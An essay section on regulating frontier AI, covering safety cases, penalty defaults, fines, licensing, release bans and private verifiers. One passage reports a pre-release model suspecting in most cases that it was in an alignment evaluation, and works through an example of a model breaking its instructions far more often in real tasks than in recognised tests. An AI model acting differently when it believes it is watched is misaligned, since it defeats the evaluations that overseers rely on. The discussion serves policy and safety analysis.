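A harsh default makes a company look for information, but some information about frontier AI may not exist. Buhl and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Companies' safety plans could then become what Lee Clarke called fantasy documents.

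Their illustrative safety case shows how much a developer might have to prove. It treats a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills 1,000 or more people has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening each year. A developer could not show that the risk is lower from a clean record alone, because 95 percent confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

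The developer therefore has to argue indirectly. For a fairly weak model, it can try to show that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use the ability.

Officials should keep the default in place when no good safety plan exists, but they will find that hard if the default blocks the whole industry's next models. They could resist pressure to lift it more easily if they could approve limited uses, such as offline research, while refusing general release.

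The evidence is even less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the model would behave the same way in real use, although the finding doesn't prove that it behaved better because of its suspicion.

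More tests do not solve this problem. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 percent of real tasks but in only 0.1 percent of the tasks it identifies as tests. A thousand recognisable tests would find about one failure, while a thousand real tasks would produce about 50. Running ten thousand tests would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1 percent rate, but would not reveal the 5 percent rate. A safety case should therefore also rely on records of real use and on evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as whether the model can physically reach the internet.

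Regulators may also lack the skill to judge what developers submit. Business groups opposing an earlier Californian audit bill called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce later objected that the seven-member commission then proposed in SB 813 would lack the expertise to judge standards for every use of AI. These opponents had an interest in avoiding regulation, but experts are in fact scarce.

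The same committee describes some remedies. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators see developers' unredacted risk reports and publish their own reviews, including whether the redactions were appropriate. Governments or a common fund could pay the evaluators so that they wouldn't depend on any one developer. The draft Great American AI Act would have a federal centre license private verifiers, who would check twice a year whether each large developer complied with the law and whether its framework was adequate. The adequacy check would improve substantially on Illinois's audits.

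Even skilled reviewers will make mistakes. Buhl and colleagues warn that inadequate safety cases may sometimes pass and that regulators may come to rely on the industry for their knowledge. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although practitioners mostly think they do. Disasters are so rare that they could hardly settle the question. A regulator could test its reviewers by giving them safety cases with deliberate errors, much as the drug company's quality manager gave laboratory staff weak samples.

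### Harm that comes before the penalty

A chicken plant that finds that its oven was too cool can hold back the meat cooked in the last half hour, but an AI developer may not be able to contain a failure in time. AI agents can attack another company within hours, and nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the harm is done before an inspector notices that the developer broke its plan, the penalty can only discourage the next breach.

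The safeguards therefore have to take effect before the harm occurs. They could include approval before internal use, a waiting period, or the resident evaluators that California's AB 1 would place inside large developers. The law could also require a developer to stop a model automatically when monitoring fails, without waiting to establish who was at fault. These measures intrude much more on a company than publishing a plan does.

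Fines may be too small even when they come in time to influence a decision. If a developer expects to earn $10 billion by breaking its plan and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, only a fine of more than $40 billion would deter it. SB 27 would allow daily fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it does not yet set the percentage.

A release ban works better than a fine against this temptation because it takes away the earnings. It is less effective if the company mainly wants the model to speed up its own research, because it could keep that advantage without selling anything. A plan should therefore lose its approval as soon as the developer breaks a central promise, and the original limits on research should return.

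### Rivals abroad and models anyone can download

A national law can require foreign developers to meet certain conditions before they sell in that country. That gives large companies a reason to comply, but it does little about a developer that publishes its model weights for free from another country. Users can download the model and run it privately, and the developer has no sales for the government to block.

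How a delay affects safety depends partly on how far ahead the regulated developers are. Suppose they lead foreign rivals by six months. If the rivals kept the same pace, a two-month review would leave the regulated developers four months ahead, while a year's delay would put them six months behind. The review might be worthwhile, because it could prevent an accident at the leading company and reveal how to protect against similar models elsewhere. But a government that sets a long delay should expect some of the danger to move abroad.

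A default that applies to every developer in a large market eases the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. An agreement with other governments could extend this effect to other markets. Without one, a country could still require its own developers to get approval before releasing model weights, because it cannot undo a release.

### What advocates of other approaches prefer

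Some campaigners would rather have a fixed prohibition than a plan that officials have to judge. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. If nobody can write an adequate plan for such a system, a moratorium is more honest than an approval process that no one should pass. The moratorium still needs a precise definition of self-improvement, because ordinary developers already use AI to write code. It also gives companies less reason to produce evidence that might show how to proceed safely.

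Licensing is closer to a penalty default. Buhl and colleagues explain that regulators in nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. A licence for AI could cover a developer's whole operation, including internal use, and the regulator could withdraw it after a serious breach. But withdrawing a licence might do so much damage that officials would hesitate to do it, particularly if much of the economy used the company's models. A licensing law would also need smaller sanctions, such as a ban on one model.

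Supporters of private oversight think government will always be too slow. Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, compared the proposed verifiers to the private board that writes American accounting standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Experts outside government can revise standards quickly and concentrate on one kind of AI. But private verifiers still need a state regulator that can dismiss them, and developers need a reason to submit to their oversight.

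Governments can create that reason by offering rewards. Britain's defence ministry requires safety cases for the equipment it buys, and a government could do the same for AI. A developer might spend $10 million on a safety case to win a contract worth $200 million. It would be less willing to delay a model for six months to win the same contract, since at $2 million a day the delay would cost about $365 million. Rewards can therefore encourage careful documentation and cheap precautions, but a developer will turn them down when the safety measures cost more than the reward.
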